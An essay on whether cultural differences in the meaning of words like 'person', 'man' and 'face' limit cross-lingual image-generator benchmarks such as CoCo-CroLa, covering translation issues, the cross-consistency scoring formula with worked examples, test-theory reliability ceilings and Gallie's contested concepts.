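# How cultural differences in the meaning of "face", "person" and "man" limit cross-cultural image benchmarks

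## The claim that word meaning limits image benchmarks

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most image generators learned mainly from English captions, but people write prompts in many languages. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, to measure how much worse a generator performs in other languages. One way to do this is to translate a single word into several languages, put each translation into the same short prompt, and check whether the pictures match. This method depends on the assumption that a word and its translation should produce matching pictures.

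An image generator might produce a white woman in a park from the prompt "a photograph of a person" and a Japanese man on a railway platform from a Japanese counterpart, "hito no shashin". Each picture shows a person, so neither is simply wrong. But neither prompt specified nationality, sex or setting, and whether the difference is a fault depends on what people want from the generator.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, aim for language neutrality, starting from the intuition that prompts with the same meaning should give similar pictures. By this standard, the language of the prompt should not have determined something that the prompt left open. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, aim for cultural adaptation. They argue that language carries cultural connotations, so pictures should reflect the culture of the prompt's language, and they count culturally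 neutral or English-biased pictures as failures. By this standard, the Japanese man is a success. Holtermann and colleagues allow exceptions to neutrality. They think that "house of the president" may properly look different in each language, but that "a medieval knight" should not. It is hard to say which of these two cases "a person" resembles.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, also describe the option of returning a set of pictures varied enough to cover the readings that the prompt allows. The pictures are then judged by their range as a set rather than individually. This leaves open what range the set should have, and English and Japanese speakers might disagree about that.

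### What Saxon and Wang claimed

Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, introduced the benchmark CoCo-CroLa. It consists of 193 nouns, including "face", "person" and "man", in English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian. Each noun fills the blank in "a photograph of ___". Roughly, an image generator does well on a word when its pictures for the translation resemble its pictures for the source language, usually English.

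In the limitations section of their paper, Saxon and Wang warn that concepts vary in "nuance or normative meaning", and they give "face", "person" and "man" as examples of culturally contested concepts. (A concept is contested when people who understand it disagree about how to apply it, partly because applying it involves a value judgement.) They write that this variation "will inevitably drive some variance in expected outputs by users across language communities", and that the result is "an unavoidable upper bound on the performance of inherently cross-cultural benchmarks".

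Saxon and Wang make the claim only in those two sentences. They report no experiment on it, don't estimate how low the upper bound is, and cite only a survey by Severin Engelmann and colleagues on what AI should infer from faces. The word "performance" is also ambiguous. It could mean the highest score a generator can reach or how well the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and a benchmark might be limited in one sense but hardly at all in the other.

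The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Saxon and Wang define a concept as a set of words, one per language, with the same meaning and analogous everyday use. They chose nouns for tangible things because such nouns tend to exist everywhere. If "person" means something different in Hebrew and in Indonesian, then by this definition it is not one concept and does not belong on the list. *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a later audit of the benchmark, acknowledges the difficulty more openly. Its limitations section describes translatability as an assumption that is acceptable for everyday objects one can reasonably take to be universal. It also calls for more linguistic and even philosophical work on fairness across languages.

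### From a prompt to a score

Word meaning could affect a score through the way an image generator processes a prompt. The generator's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which guide another part of the generator as it builds a picture, usually from random noise. Because the starting noise varies, one prompt yields many different pictures, which is why Saxon and Wang generated ten for each word in each language. Some commercial generators add a step before encoding. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google's Imagen 3 expands the user's prompt by default, so the generator may not receive the words the user typed.

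A short prompt leaves nearly everything in the picture unspecified, including age, clothes, light and background. Hutchinson and colleagues explain that when a prompt is vague, a generator is likely to rely on correlations in its training data. Its pictures for the word "person" in a given language therefore reflect what accompanied that word in the training captions, which may not be what speakers of the language have in mind.

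Comparing the pictures requires another model. Saxon and Wang used CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts. CLIP assigns each image an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar images get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths. For two-number lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

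Two pictures can have similar embeddings even if a person would not call them the same. The first version of the benchmark translated "bike" into Japanese as "baiku", which means a motorcycle, and the generator AltDiffusion drew motorcycles. When Saxon and colleagues substituted the word for bicycle, the score rose by less than 0.03. For "suit" in Chinese, which the first version had translated with a word meaning "to be suitable", the correction raised the same generator's score by more than 0.3. The score therefore reflects some differences in meaning much more than others, depending on how the resulting pictures look.

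*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. It reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) draws on the educational psychologist Samuel Messick for the point that validity, strictly, belongs to a use of the score rather than to the test itself. It also uses his term "construct-irrelevant variance" for cases where scores depend on something other than the attribute under test.

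This is the most useful way to read the 2023 warning. If a benchmark is meant to measure a generator's command of Japanese, and the score falls because Japanese speakers rightly expect different pictures, the fall is construct-irrelevant. Saxon and Wang offered some evidence of validity from a small pilot study, in which generators that failed on a single word also failed on elaborate prompts containing it. That supports reading a low score as a lack of ability, but it doesn't show what speakers expect.

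### Four ways in which translations differ

A translation equivalent is the word that a dictionary or translator gives for a word in another language. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) gives the example of English "dog", French "chien" and Finnish "koira". Under the paper's functional definition, two words mean the same if speakers of the two languages use them in the same contexts, so equivalence is a matter of degree. For example, English "impressed" is positive, while Italian "impressionato" is more negative, though each is a standard translation of the other. Four kinds of difference between such pairs matter for pictures.

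A word and its translation may differ in which things they cover. Brown's *Hand and Arm* found that 228 of 617 languages have one word for both hand and arm, while the other 389 have separate words. CoCo-CroLa lists "hand" and "arm" as separate entries. A speaker of a language with one word for both could accept a picture of a whole arm where an English speaker would want a hand.

Two words can also cover the same things but differ in prototype, the most typical example a word brings to mind. Hutchinson and colleagues use the prompt "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" to show how much interpretation depends on the reader's culture. People everywhere might agree that breakfast is the first meal of the day and still picture quite different food.

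Normative meaning is the part of a word's meaning that concerns what something ought to be. The title of Leslie (2015), *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*, comes from a remark by an acquaintance who knew the sex of everyone involved. "Man" in its descriptive sense applies to men, but Leslie proposes that it also has a normative sense, which applies to someone who exemplifies the ideals of manhood, such as taking charge. Two languages could then have words for "man" that apply to exactly the same people while their speakers attach different ideals to them. Leslie's examples are all English, so the analysis suggests this possibility, but researchers still need to compare languages.

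A translation may have senses that the original lacks. Spanish "tienda" can mean a tent or a shop, so a generator that draws a shop for "tienda" has drawn a correct meaning of the word.

Some of these differences are easier to fix than others. Saxon and colleagues removed an ambiguity by replacing "tienda" with "tienda de acampar", a camping tent. A more exact word or phrase will often fix a difference in coverage too. It is much less clear how a translator could fix a difference in prototypes or ideals, because another language's word for "man" may be a correct translation by ordinary standards and still bring a different figure to mind. If word meaning sets an unavoidable limit, that limit must come mostly from prototypes and normative meaning, and Saxon and Wang do list translation errors as a separate limitation.

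### Foreseen and desired pictures

The phrase "expected outputs" can mean the pictures people predict or the pictures they think should appear. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a boss who looks male. A user could predict that result and still object to it, and two language communities could both predict it but disagree about whether the boss should look male.

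People combine the two kinds of expectation when they judge what is normal or prototypical. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked participants how much television people watch in a day on average, how much would be ideal, and how much is normal. The mean answer for the normal amount was 3.0 hours, between the means for the average (4.0) and the ideal (2.3). In another study, 542 people rated short descriptions of members of eight categories, including grandmothers, dogs and salads. Some rated how average each example was, some how ideal, and some how good or prototypical an example it was of its category. Each extra point of averageness on the seven-point scale went with 0.52 points of prototypicality, and each extra point of idealness with 0.39. Averageness alone accounted for half of the variation in prototypicality, and the two together for 87 percent. For example, participants rated a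 sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as more prototypical than a grumpier one whom they considered more average.

This is one way normative meaning could affect pictures. If ideals help to shape people's idea of a typical grandmother, they may also help to shape their idea of a typical man, and communities with different ideals would then picture a typical man differently. However, Bear and Knobe did not compare language communities, and their categories did not include "person", "man" or "face".

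Researchers who study expected pictures have to choose which kind to ask about. Nayak and colleagues partly separated the kinds by asking raters in ten countries how well a picture fitted its prompt and, as a different question, whether it contained a stereotype. Fit included details the prompt only implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

### What has to be true

The claim compresses an argument with three steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

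1. The meanings of translation equivalents differ between language communities.
2. The difference in meaning changes the pictures that speakers expect.
3. The change in expected pictures is large enough to distort the benchmark's scores.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that meanings differ, given examples like "impressionato". But the difference between languages has to exceed the disagreement among speakers of each one. English speakers argue about what makes a real man, and if Japanese speakers argue along the same lines, the concept is contested in both languages but doesn't differ between them. A language community can also include several cultures. Spanish is spoken in many countries, and a benchmark with one Spanish column treats all its speakers as one group.

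The link between word meaning and pictures is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a difference in meaning may not show in a picture. Leslie thinks people prefer the descriptive sense of a word like "man" in most contexts, and "a photograph of a man" seems a clear example of such a context. Second, people may expect different pictures even when a word means the same thing to them. In "a man counting money in a car", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, the look of the banknotes and the side of the steering wheel depend on the country, but the meaning of "money" does not. If Japanese speakers expect a Japanese face for "person", the reason may simply be that most of the people they see are Japanese. A benchmark would suffer whether expectations differed because of meaning or because of what people usually see, but only a difference in meaning would support what Saxon and Wang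 wrote about normative meaning.

The 2023 paper does not estimate how much the effect changes the scores, which is what matters to anyone who uses them. The three named words make up 1.6 percent of the 193-word list, so even a large effect confined to them would barely change the average. The list also contains about thirty other words for people, from "baby" to "judge", and an effect on all of those would change the average more. Any effect on the scores also depends on whether the similarity score detects the change, which the bicycle and motorcycle example shows is uncertain. If every generator's Japanese score fell equally, their ranking in Japanese would stay the same, but someone comparing a generator's Japanese and English scores could be misled into concluding that it knows less Japanese.

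## How a cross-language benchmark scores a concept and why it has a ceiling

The upper bound that Saxon and Wang warn about depends on both what words mean and how CoCo-CroLa turns pictures into a score. Under its scoring formula, two generators can produce equally suitable pictures and get different scores, and a generator can raise its score by producing pictures that suit local speakers less well.

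### Choosing and translating the nouns

Saxon and Wang automated most of the work so that others could add languages without recruiting speakers. They took the 2,000 most frequent words from lists based on television captions and contemporary fiction, and added the class names from CIFAR100, a standard collection of labelled images. Four commercial services, including Google Translate and Baidu, translated the words into the other six languages.

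A program then checked each translation against BabelNet, a multilingual network that groups words by sense, partly by using links between Wikipedia articles in different languages. The program discarded words that BabelNet did not list as nouns and words that lacked a translation in any of the languages. That left about 250 words, which Saxon and Wang cut to 193 by removing those that could also be verbs, such as "hike".

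A link in BabelNet is evidence that two words cover roughly the same things. But an English article and a Japanese article can both be about men even if their readers picture different men. Checking for a link can therefore catch some differences in coverage, but not in prototype or normative meaning.

### Scoring the pictures

The generator under test produces ten pictures for each word in each language. Saxon and Wang translated the phrase "a photograph of ___" by hand and used a program to fill in the blank, so some prompts are ungrammatical, such as "a photograph of dog". They tried other articles and other words for "photograph" in English, Spanish and Chinese, and found that these changes had little effect.

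CLIP then gives each picture an embedding. The cross-consistency score is the average similarity between the pictures from the test language and the pictures from the source language. If *t*ᵢ stands for the embeddings of the *n* test-language pictures and *s*ⱼ for those of the *n* source-language pictures, then:

cross-consistency = (1 / *n*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(*t*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

With ten pictures in each language, the formula averages 100 comparisons. Saxon and Wang use the result as a stand-in for correctness because a direct check would need a program that can recognise every object on the list.

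The benchmark has three other scores. Self-consistency is the average similarity among the pictures for one word in one language. Distinctiveness compares those pictures with pictures for other words, to catch a generator that draws much the same scene whatever the prompt. The last score compares each picture with CLIP's embedding of the English word, so it depends on English too. None of the four scores involves asking a speaker of the test language about the pictures.

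Saxon and Wang tested nine generators. The table gives the average cross-consistency scores of three of them, multiplied by 100, with English as the source language.

| Generator | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 34 | 31 | 29 | 37 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 38 | 43 |

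Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained mainly on English captions, scored 45 points lower in Japanese than in English. For AltDiffusion, whose text encoder was trained on several languages including Japanese, the gap was nine points. More recently, *WeGenBench* (2026) found that recent generators scored on average only 0.4 to 5.0 points lower for Chinese prompts than for English ones. It measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so its points are not equivalent to CoCo-CroLa's, but a leading generator today is unlikely to have a gap like that of Stable Diffusion 2.

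The English column compares English pictures with other English pictures, so a score of 76 means that Stable Diffusion 2's English pictures for a word tend to resemble one another, which they could do even if they were wrong. DALL-E 2's lower score indicates more varied pictures, some of them wrong. Its English pictures for "prince" included toys and dogs. A varied English set also makes high scores harder to reach in the other languages. The two generators have almost the same Spanish score, but it is 22 points below the English score for Stable Diffusion 2 and only six points below for DALL-E 2.

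In practice, averages on this benchmark run from about 30 for failure to about 75 for pictures that closely match. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 29 in Hebrew, even though it seems to have drawn vaguely Israeli outdoor scenes for words as different as "dog" and "airplane". In their pilot study, Saxon and Wang treated a score below 50 as one sign that a generator did not know a word.

### Errors in the translations

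Saxon and colleagues audited the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese word lists in 2024. They marked 4.7 percent of the Spanish translations, 8.8 percent of the Chinese and 12.9 percent of the Japanese as candidate errors. These rates are worst cases, since they include translations that the checkers merely found too formal or too casual. Other translations were plainly wrong, such as the Japanese entry for "rock", which meant rock music, and the Spanish entry for "kid", which was "cabrito", a young goat.

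Two of the researchers each read through a list for about ten minutes, marked whatever looked wrong, and then consulted dictionaries and sometimes native speakers. One was a native speaker of Chinese, but neither was a native speaker of Spanish or Japanese. They were looking for wrong words, so the audit can't show whether a correct word brings a different picture to mind.

A concept's score can depend heavily on which of several acceptable words the benchmark uses. The Chinese list translated "father" as "baba", which is close to "daddy". When Saxon and colleagues replaced it with the more formal "fuqin", AltDiffusion's score rose by about 0.14. Replacing "josei" with "onna", another Japanese word for "woman", raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by 0.11 and lowered AltDiffusion's by about 0.04. Some of this is chance, because each score came from only nine pictures per language. But these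 changes are as large as the effects that differences in expected pictures might plausibly have, so a researcher who found a drop of 0.1 for "woman" in Japanese could not assume that culture was the cause.

A correction can also make a translation worse. For "men", the audit's candidate correction replaced a Chinese word for "man" or "men" with a phrase that means "many people", and AltDiffusion's score fell by about 0.41. Chinese nouns usually don't mark the plural, so a checker who tries to preserve the plural of "men" can easily lose the meaning "male".

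Spanish poses the opposite problem. A male teacher is a "maestro" and a female teacher is a "maestra", so a translator has to choose a sex that the English word "teacher" leaves open. Saxon and colleagues point out that the first version of the benchmark can't handle this, since it has one slot per word. If the slot holds "maestro" and the generator correctly draws men, its score will depend on how many of the teachers it drew for the English prompt were men. This can happen without any mistranslation or any difference in how the two communities think about teachers.

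These problems are separate from the weakness in CLIP that hid the confusion of bicycles with motorcycles. Better translations would remove some of them, but the audit still assumed that everyday nouns can be translated and still used the English pictures as the standard.

### English as the standard after 2023

Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) built NeoBabel, an image generator for English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, and introduced a measure called cross-lingual consistency. It uses the pictures from the English prompt as the reference set and averages their cosine similarity to the pictures from the other five languages. This is CoCo-CroLa's formula with the other languages pooled. They reason that a generator with a language-independent understanding should produce similar pictures for equivalent prompts.

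NeoBabel scored 0.79 with embeddings from EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, and 0.61 with embeddings from DINOv2, which is more sensitive to layout and visual structure. BLIP3-o, a larger generator, scored 0.77 and 0.45. So two generators can look almost equally consistent or very different depending on the embedding model, and any ceiling on the score will also depend on that model.

The ceiling is probably less of a problem here than in CoCo-CroLa, because Derakhshani and colleagues used long, detailed prompts. One specifies a glass bottle of green liquid with vines growing out of it and coins beneath it, which leaves much less to the reader's expectations than "a photograph of a person" does. Derakhshani and colleagues criticise systems that translate prompts into English for losing cultural meaning, and give the example of the Dutch word "gezellig", which combines cosiness with conviviality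 and belonging. But a generator's score on their own consistency measure would fall if it drew something for "gezellig" that Dutch speakers recognised and the English prompt did not produce.

Scores that compare pictures with text can also use English as the standard. *BAFIS* (2026), a test of occupational bias, used CLIP to compare pictures generated from German prompts with the German and English wording of those prompts. The pictures generally matched the English wording better, probably because CLIP learned mostly from English captions. This gives researchers a practical reason to keep English as the standard, even if they have no view about whose expectations should count. *BAFIS* also used a fixed English reference prompt, "A photo of the face of a person", which contains two of the three words that Saxon and Wang singled out.

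### Why a copy scores higher

The ceiling follows from the cross-consistency formula in a few lines. First scale every embedding to length 1, which is what normalising means. The cosine of two embeddings is then just their dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. The average of all the dot products between two sets equals the dot product of the two averages:

cross-consistency = *t̄* · *s̄* = ‖*t̄*‖ × ‖*s̄*‖ × cos θ

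Here *t̄* and *s̄* are the mean embeddings of the test-language and source-language pictures, and θ is the angle between the two means. The score therefore depends only on the mean of each set of pictures.

The length ‖*t̄*‖ shows how varied the set is. If all the pictures have the same embedding, the mean has length 1. If the embeddings point in different directions, they partly cancel and the mean is shorter. When the two sets are equally varied, so that their means have the same length, the score is highest if θ is zero and the means point the same way. A generator that reproduces the English mix of pictures achieves this, while one that meets different local expectations, and whose mean points elsewhere, scores lower however good its pictures are.

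If the sets are not equally varied, a faithful copy no longer scores highest. Drawing less varied pictures lengthens a generator's mean vector, so the generator will outscore the copy as long as its pictures stay close to the English mean.

### A worked example

Suppose that pictures of a person come in two kinds, which might differ in the person's apparent origin, clothes or pose. The arithmetic is the same in each case. Two pictures have an average similarity of 0.8 if they are of the same kind and 0.5 if they are of different kinds. English speakers expect 80 percent of the pictures to be of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, while the other community expects 30 percent and 70 percent. The generator's English pictures match what English speakers expect.

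The score depends on how often a picture from the test language and a picture from English are of the same kind. For a generator that meets local expectations, the share of such pairs is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The other 62 percent of pairs are mixed, so the score is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.614. The table compares this generator with two others.

| Pictures in the test language | First kind / second kind | Pairs of the same kind | Score | Distance from the local mix |
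|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet local expectations | 30 / 70 | 38% | 0.614 | 0 points |
| Copy the English mix | 80 / 20 | 68% | 0.704 | 50 points |
| Only the first kind | 100 / 0 | 80% | 0.740 | 70 points |

The benchmark ranks the generators in exactly the reverse order of how well they serve local speakers. Local speakers expect a certain kind of picture 70 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring generator never draws it. That generator does not serve English speakers especially well either, because they expect some variety.

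The numbers are invented, but the example gives a general formula. Let *w* be the similarity within a kind and *c* the similarity across kinds. Let *p* be the share of the first kind that English speakers expect and *q* the share that local speakers expect. A generator that meets local expectations scores below a copy by:

loss = (*w* − *c*) × (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

In the example, the loss is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. If any factor is near zero, so is the loss. If CLIP hardly distinguishes the two kinds, as with bicycles and motorcycles, *w* − *c* is close to zero and the score barely changes. If English speakers expect an even split, 2*p* − 1 is zero and every mix gets the same score. If the two communities expect the same mix, *p* − *q* is zero.

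The loss can also be negative. If local speakers expected 95 percent of the pictures to be of the first kind, a generator that matched this expectation would score 0.731, higher than a copy. A difference in expected pictures therefore lowers the score when local speakers expect fewer of the pictures that dominate the English set, and raises it when they expect more.

"Upper bound" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem, because a generator can score more than 0.614 in the example. A generator that does so has moved away from what local speakers expect, so the best generator for those speakers scores lower than worse ones. Knowing the 0.614 figure would not correct this ranking.

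The distortion affects users who treat a higher score as better. All three generators in the example would clear the 0.5 threshold that Saxon and Wang used in their pilot study, so a user who only wanted to know whether each generator understood the word would reach the right answer.

### When the English pictures miss the mark

The worked example favored the benchmark by assuming that the generator's English pictures match what English speakers expect. CoCo-CroLa does not check this. It uses whatever each generator draws from the English prompt as the standard for that generator.

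Suppose that English speakers expect the same 80/20 mix, but the generator draws 95 percent of its English pictures of a person from the first kind. The English set's score against itself rises from 0.704 to 0.772, although the pictures now suit English speakers less well. In the other language, the score of a generator that meets local expectations falls from 0.614 to 0.596. The benchmark would give the wrong generator the higher score even if both communities expected the 80/20 mix, because a generator that gave local speakers this mix would score 0.731, while one that copied the stereotyped English pictures would score 0.772.

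Errors in the English pictures have a similar effect. If DALL-E 2 drew perfect princes from the Japanese prompt, the toys and dogs among its English pictures would still lower its score. Each generator's Japanese pictures are judged against its own English ones, so a difference between two generators' Japanese scores may come from their English pictures. A low score for "person" in Japanese is therefore weak evidence about Japanese expectations unless someone has also checked what English speakers expect.

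### How much the benchmark's average changes

Of the 193 nouns, 32 name people, counting "family" and "police". If a generator lost 0.09 on each of these by meeting local expectations, its average over the whole list would fall by 32 × 0.09 / 193, or about 0.015, which is 1.5 points on the scale of the 2023 results. Another 16 words, including "face", "hair" and "smile", name parts of the body or facial expressions. If the generator lost as much on each of those too, the total fall would be 2.2 points.

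These amounts are small next to some of the differences that Saxon and Wang found. Stable Diffusion 2's gap between English and Japanese was 30 times as large as a distortion of 1.5 points. No plausible difference in what speakers expect of a person could explain that gap, which arose because the generator had learned little Japanese. But the same distortion would be almost a third of AltDiffusion's five-point gap between English and Spanish.

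The ceiling therefore matters more for a single concept than for the average, and more for strong generators than for weak ones. A user who looks up the score for "person" sees the full loss of 0.09. As generators get better at a language, weakness in that language explains less of the gap, so other causes account for a larger share.

The audit gives this second point some support. Saxon and colleagues used a text model to measure how much closer in meaning each correction brought the translation to the English word. For AltDiffusion, corrections that brought the translation closer tended to raise the score more, with correlations of 0.73 in Japanese and Chinese and 0.90 in Spanish. Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed no significant relation in any of the three languages. A generator has to handle a language well before a change of wording can affect its pictures predictably, and the same should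 hold for subtler differences between words.

Small distortions can also matter when the leading generators have similar scores. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) ranked 18 generators with English prompts and again with Chinese ones. GPT Image 1.5 scored 60.4 on the English prompts and Nano Banana 2.0 scored 59.6, but GPT Image 1.5 ranked below Nano Banana 2.0 on the Chinese prompts. The ceiling on cross-consistency can't explain this reversal, because the benchmark does not use English pictures as its standard. But the 0.8-point margin is smaller than the distortion estimated above, so a benchmark that did use English pictures could easily put two such generators in the wrong order.

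However, the ceiling can change the ranking only if the generators differ in how far they adapt to the language of the prompt. If they all produce the same pictures as they do for English prompts, none is penalized. Current systems come close to this with cultural values. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the prompt from English to Chinese left the prevailing cultural values in the pictures unchanged in all six systems tested. The ceiling might therefore have little effect on today's rankings but still put the first generator that adapts well at a disadvantage.

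### The ceiling on validity

A benchmark's validity can also have a ceiling. To check whether the cross-consistency score reflects what Japanese speakers want, researchers could ask Japanese speakers to rate the pictures and then correlate the ratings with the scores. Even if the score measured this perfectly, the correlation would fall below the maximum of 1 because ratings contain errors.

Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the accuracy of tests, has a standard way to calculate the shortfall. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies it to programs that grade essays. Each human rating is the sum of a true score and a random error, where the true score is the average that an essay would receive from the whole population of raters. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores:

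reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Errors in the ratings weaken the correlation, so even a program that predicted the true scores exactly would correlate with the actual ratings at only the square root of their reliability (the attenuation formula). If the reliability is 0.5, the highest possible correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. A second panel of raters would correlate with the first at only 0.5, because its ratings would contain errors too.

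A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for matters of taste. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) used 60 songs that listeners had rated for emotional intensity. Cumlin split the listeners randomly into two halves, and the average ratings of the two halves correlated at about 0.50. A metric that correlated with such ratings at 0.65 might seem mediocre, although it would be close to the maximum.

More raters raise this maximum, because their errors tend to cancel. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, uses the standard formula for the effect, named after Spearman and Brown. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *n* ratings has reliability:

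*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a single rating of how safe a place looks in an image has a reliability of only 0.138. By the two formulas, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.37 with one rating per image, at 0.73 with the average of seven, and at 0.94 with the average of 50. With enough raters, random error puts almost no ceiling on the correlation.

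Adding raters does not remove a real difference between language communities. The true score in Uto's model is an average over one population of raters, and another population can have a different average. Cumlin's method likewise assumes that repeated ratings come from similar groups of people with similar biases. If English and Japanese speakers expect different pictures, each picture has two true scores, and adding Japanese raters only makes the estimate of the Japanese score more precise.

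Suppose the true scores of the two communities correlate at 0.8. A metric that perfectly predicted the English true scores would correlate with the average Japanese ratings at 0.8 times the square root of their reliability, which is 0.57 if the reliability is 0.5. As more Japanese raters were added, the correlation would approach 0.8, because averaging removes random error. The remaining gap below a perfect correlation would come from disagreement between the communities.

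A metric designed for both communities could do better than one based on English speakers alone. If the two sets of true scores correlate at 0.8, a metric that predicted their average would correlate with each at √((1 + 0.8) / 2), or 0.95. If they correlated at only 0.2, the best compromise would reach 0.77 with each. So for concepts on which communities mostly agree, a shared standard would lose little accuracy, provided it reflected both communities and not just English speakers. Identifying those concepts requires ratings from speakers of both languages.

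### Three kinds of bias

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they began giving translated tests to people in different countries. They call a difference in scores "bias" when it does not correspond to a difference in the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) stresses that such bias is systematic, meaning that it would appear again if someone repeated the study, whereas random errors would change.

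van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, divide bias into three kinds. Construct bias occurs when the thing that a test measures is not the same in each group. Their example is filial piety, the qualities of a good son or daughter. In China it includes a readiness to support one's parents financially in old age, which has only a marginal place in the Western idea, so a questionnaire based on the Western idea would miss part of what Chinese respondents mean.

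Method bias comes from the way a test works. In a study by Deregowski and Serpell, Scottish and Zambian children did equally well when they sorted miniature models of animals and vehicles, but the Scottish children did better when they sorted photographs of the models. The photographs added a difficulty unrelated to sorting.

Item bias affects a single question. If a general geography test asks for the capital of Poland, pupils in central Europe have an advantage over pupils in Australia who know just as much geography.

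CoCo-CroLa can have method, item and construct bias. CLIP's mostly English training could cause method bias, because it may affect every word in a language. If only "man", "person" and a few other words bring different pictures to mind across languages, the benchmark has item bias. Construct bias would be more serious, because "knowing a concept" would then mean different things in different languages. For instance, a generator might need one typical picture for an English word but a wide range of pictures for its Japanese translation. Saxon and Wang's three examples suggest item bias, but their conclusion that the limit is unavoidable for cross-cultural benchmarks in general would fit construct bias better.

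Psychologists test a question for bias statistically by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. If those people still differ on the question, it is biased. The same check would work for image benchmarks: a researcher could take generators that do about as well in Japanese as other generators do in English, and see whether "man" scores unusually low in Japanese. A low score would not prove that the word's meaning was the cause, since Japanese captions containing it might be scarce. But the check would show which words to examine further, and Saxon and Wang's design already produces the word-by-word scores needed.

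The kind of bias also determines which comparisons are still valid. If a bias lowers all the Japanese scores by the same amount, van de Vijver and Tanzer's analysis still allows comparisons within Japanese, just as one can compare two temperatures in Celsius without knowing how to convert them to Kelvin. The bias in the worked example, however, lowers the score of the generator that adapts but not that of the copy, so it can put generators in the wrong order even within a single language.

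## Accounts of "person", "man" and "face" in philosophy and anthropology

Saxon and Wang call "face", "person" and "man" culturally contested without saying what people disagree about. Philosophers and anthropologists have written at length about disagreements over who counts as a person, what makes someone a real man and how people lose face, but few of these disagreements concern anything a camera could record.

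### What makes a concept contested

The standard account is by the philosopher Gallie, whose *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) compares two arguments about a painting. People who argue over whether the artist used oils or tempera agree about what the words mean, and one side has the facts wrong. People who argue over whether it is a work of art may have different ideas of what a work of art is. Gallie thought arguments over art, democracy, social justice or a Christian life could go on forever and still be reasonable, because each side has respectable evidence and no general principle decides between them.

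Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays best. All the teams learned by imitating the same original team, but each admires something different in how that team played.

Gallie used this model to derive seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The table shows whether "person", "man" and "face" meet these conditions, using the sense of each word most likely to meet them.

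| Condition | "Person" as a moral status | "Man" as an ideal | "Face" as social standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the concept credits someone with a valued achievement | Only if people earn personhood | Yes | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What counts can change in unpredictable ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
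| Each side knows that others contest its use | Yes, for example over abortion | Yes | Rarely |
| All sides acknowledge the same exemplar | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly sustains or improves the achievement | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

"Face" fits the fifth condition poorly because people compete to gain or keep face but seldom argue about what it is. None of the three words easily meets the condition about an exemplar. People who argue about manhood have many heroes in mind but none whose authority they all accept. Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confusions, in which people use one word for different things and only think they disagree.

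In their everyday descriptive senses, all three words fail the first condition because using them does not credit anyone with an achievement. Examples are "persons" on a sign that limits a lift to eight persons, and "face" on a passport form that requires a photograph of the applicant's face.

Gallie's fifth condition, that people use a contested concept against other people's uses of it, also raises a problem for Saxon and Wang's claim. Hebrew speakers do not use their word for "man" against the Indonesian word, and most of them do not know how Indonesian speakers use it. Gallie describes people who argue about a concept they share, whereas Saxon and Wang are worried about communities that may never have argued at all.

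Communities can share a contested concept. Gallie allowed that the exemplar of democracy might be several independent traditions with similar aims. But communities that share a concept may well have the same internal disagreements about it, in similar proportions, in which case their expected pictures would not differ.

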